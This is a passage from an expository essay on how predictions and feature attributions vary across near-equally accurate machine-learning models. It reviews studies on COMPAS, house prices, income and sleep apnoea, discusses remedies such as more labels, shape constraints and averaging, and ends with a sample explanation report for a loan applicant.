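| Breast cancer | 35.3 | 3.6 |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8 | 1.2 |
| Rearrest | 51.4 | 5.4 |

Nearly every apnoea patient's predicted risk could be quite different under some alternative model, yet no single alternative changes more than 1.2 per cent of the predictions that much. Comparing the chosen model with one or two alternatives would therefore miss most of the ambiguity. The tolerance is generous, however. The definition adds it to the loss, and a rise of 0.01 in average log loss equals the noise tolerance, 1.92/n, only when n, the number of rows, is 192. With more rows, the figures mainly describe how much individual predictions can differ between models with similar overall losses.

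For models that assign a probability to each class, *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proposes a single score for how much the predictions of near-best models differ at an input. The score is 1 if all these models agree, and it equals the number of classes if, for each class, some near-best model assigns it a probability of one. For the lender's default prediction, which has two classes, the score would range from 1 to 2.

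Fisher and colleagues studied explanations of a model as a whole. Their measure, model reliance, is the ratio of a model's loss after shuffling some features to its ordinary loss. They fitted kernel models to COMPAS's violent-reoffending scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a model as near-best if its loss was at most a tenth above the reference model's. Shuffling race and sex multiplied the reference model's loss by 1.09, but the factor ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 across the near-best models. For age, prior offences and a felony charge, the reference value was 2.78 and the range 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, which supports the conclusion that, compared with the other three features, race and sex, or unmeasured features related to them, are less important to COMPAS. The conclusion also assumes that some near-best model relies on these features as much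 as COMPAS does. Since the measure averages over defendants, it is little help in explaining the prediction for an unusual one.

Laberge and colleagues examined individual predictions from additive models of house prices, which ran from about 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. They counted a model as near-best if its error was within about 200 dollars of the best model's. For the cheapest house, priced at 52,000 dollars, the near-best models predicted between 40,000 and 83,000. The best model gave the absence of a garage a clearly negative attribution, but other near-best models disagreed about the sign. For a house priced at 466,000 dollars, all near-best models ranked the quality of materials and finish first, but they predicted between 350,000 and 415,000, so even the highest prediction was more than 50,000 dollars too low. Agreement among near-best models reflects the class of models chosen,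 and all of them can be wrong about the same house.

They also fitted kernel models to COMPAS scores and compared two defendants, a 22-year-old Black man with a score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. In the best model, race accounted for part of the gap. In other models within a 2 per cent tolerance, race had a negative attribution, but age made the largest contribution in all of them. The attributions are integrated gradients, which add up the model's slope along a line between the two cases, not Shapley values. The loss included a penalty, so the range also depends on that penalty.

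Their third study used random forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one woman with a high income, the predicted probability ranged from 0.038 to 0.196, and no forest in the set gave sex an important role. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could cite this in court as proof that none of its models relied on sex. That claim is too strong, because the set contained only forests of at least 798 trees from one pool of 1,000, all grown with the same settings, and so excluded most of the models the company might have used.

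*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) looks for sets of explanations rather than sets of models. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model to low error. The average size of the attribution to credit history was 31.25 under the true formula and between 27.7 and 35.4 in the fitted models. Two of the five models reversed the order of the two least important features. The features were independent and evenly spread, so explanations can evidently differ between models even without rare combinations of features.

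Li also proves that a small shift in the population can expose an error in a region where inputs were rare. In the lending example, if student homeowners became 10 per cent of borrowers, a model whose predictions for them were off by a month would have an expected loss 0.10 higher, an increase equal to the original training loss.

As a remedy, Li proposes a collection of explanations in words, written by a large language model. Each explanation must be close to the true one and help a model predict well. The lender could not check closeness for a real applicant, because it doesn't know the true explanation. Predictive help is an average over cases, so an explanation that was wrong only about student homeowners would pass that test. The method may improve explanations of common patterns, but it doesn't measure how far an attribution could move at one rare input.

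### Data density and the width of the range

Two of these studies also relate the range to the amount of data at an input. Watson-Daniels and colleagues counted exact duplicates and found that, across their data sets, fewer than 10 per cent of cases with more than 20 duplicates were ambiguous. In simulated data with two groups of unequal size, the smaller group had more ambiguous cases. In the rearrest data, the cases of 98 per cent of Hispanic defendants were ambiguous, compared with 39 per cent for African American defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants.

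Laberge and colleagues show the same pattern in a forest trained on one normally distributed feature. The range of predictions widened towards both ends of the data, because some trees were trained without the outermost points. But beyond the training data, each tree repeats its outermost prediction, so the range stops widening no matter how far away the new input is.

Rare inputs do not always have a wide range. In simulations by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, outliers were often ambiguous when they lay close to the boundary between the two predicted classes, but less so when they lay far from it. A logistic regression adds up its features to obtain the log odds, and when the log odds are extreme, changing them has little effect on the probability. Raising them from −5 to −4 increases the probability from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, whereas going from −0.5 to 0.5 increases it from 38 to 62 per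 cent. The narrow range at a distant outlier therefore depends on the assumption that the log odds stay linear in the features that far out.

These results agree with the direction the formula predicts, but they don't test whether the half-width falls as 1/√k, the rate the formula gives for a class with one free number per input.

### What each remedy adds

Labels at the input are the only remedy that brings in evidence about it. For a half-width of at most δ, a class with one free number per input needs

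k ≥ nε/δ²

matching rows. At the noise tolerance, nε is 3.84σ², or 0.384 for the lender. A half-width of 0.1 months therefore takes 39 loans to student homeowners, 29 more than the lender has. Ordinary lending would produce those 29 along with about 29,000 other loans. A small programme that deliberately approves such applicants would be faster, although the lender would still have to wait for repayment and accept the risk of loans that it might otherwise refuse.

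The same labels can improve explanations for other people. With 100 loans to student homeowners instead of ten, the half-width of the range for the marginal attribution of a student without a home would fall from 0.023 to about 0.013 months. Ninety more loans to students without a home would barely change it. With the weights held fixed, one more loan narrows the range most if it comes from the group with the largest ratio |w(z)|/p(z), so the lender should sample that group next.

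A constraint on the model's shape narrows the range of explanations by assumption, even with no matching rows. Suppose the lender deletes the ten loans but assumes that owning a home never lengthens the delay and being a student never shortens it. A student homeowner's prediction must then lie between the 0.5 months of other homeowners and the 2.0 months of students without a home. Under conditional averages, the attribution to being a student lies between 0.45 and 1.20 months, apart from sampling noise, whereas it has no limits without the assumption. A smoothness penalty works similarly for continuous features. The lender should name any such constraint in the explanation and test it on groups with enough outcomes to refute it.

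Averaging many models makes an explanation more stable but adds no information about the input. For squared error, the averaged model's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, so averaging near-best models just gives another near-best model. Its attributions are the averages of its members' attributions.

The average of Laberge and colleagues' five networks had a test error of 0.42, lower than any single network's. But it attributed 4.65 to one feature and 3.90 to another, although the simulation treated the two features identically. Fisher and colleagues add that many different averages may fit equally well, so the original problem can recur among the averages.

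Declining to explain is reasonable when the range is too wide for the purpose. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention withholding the prediction or passing the case to a human expert. Doing this for everyone with an ambiguous risk would leave 95.8 per cent of patients without a prediction from their apnoea model, so whether the policy is usable depends on the tolerance chosen. Laberge and colleagues instead omit individual statements, which preserves more of the explanation. A lender in the United States must still give reasons for a refusal, but it can leave the decision to a loan officer, who must then state them.

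### A sample report for the applicant

The following report is for a student who owns a home. It uses the model with four free numbers and the noise tolerance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model predicts a delay of 1.5 months. The average prediction for all borrowers is 1.1 months. |
| Matching loans | Ten of 10,000 past loans went to students who owned a home. Of all past borrowers, 2,000 were students and 2,000 owned a home. |
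| Range of the prediction | Models that fit the past loans about equally well predict between 1.3 and 1.7 months. |
| Contribution of being a student | Adds 0.95 months (range 0.85 to 1.04). |
| Contribution of owning a home | Subtracts 0.55 months (range 0.45 to 0.64). |
| Points on which these models agree | Being a student raises the prediction, owning a home lowers it, and being a student has the larger effect. |
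| Choice of averages | Conditional: each contribution compares average predictions for past borrowers who share the applicant's known features. |
| Assumptions | Delays vary as much among student homeowners as among other borrowers. The loans are independent, and new borrowers resemble past ones. Each range is a 95 per cent range for that figure alone. |
| Effect of a looser standard | If a rise of 0.001 in training loss counts as a tie, the prediction can be anything from 0.5 to 2.5 months, and the models no longer agree on which feature has the larger effect. |

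The lender should keep a technical record of the formula or search method, the tolerance, the model class and the number of rows behind each average. If the lender used a search or repeated training, it should also record the number of runs and describe the result as a minimum range.

Without the ten matching loans, the report would state that the lender has no record of a student who owned a home, and that the prediction of 1.5 months is based on the assumption that the two effects are additive. It would replace the range from the data with 0.5 to 2.0 months and name the two assumptions about direction behind those limits. Being a student would add 0.45 to 1.20 months, and owning a home would subtract 0.30 to 1.05 months.
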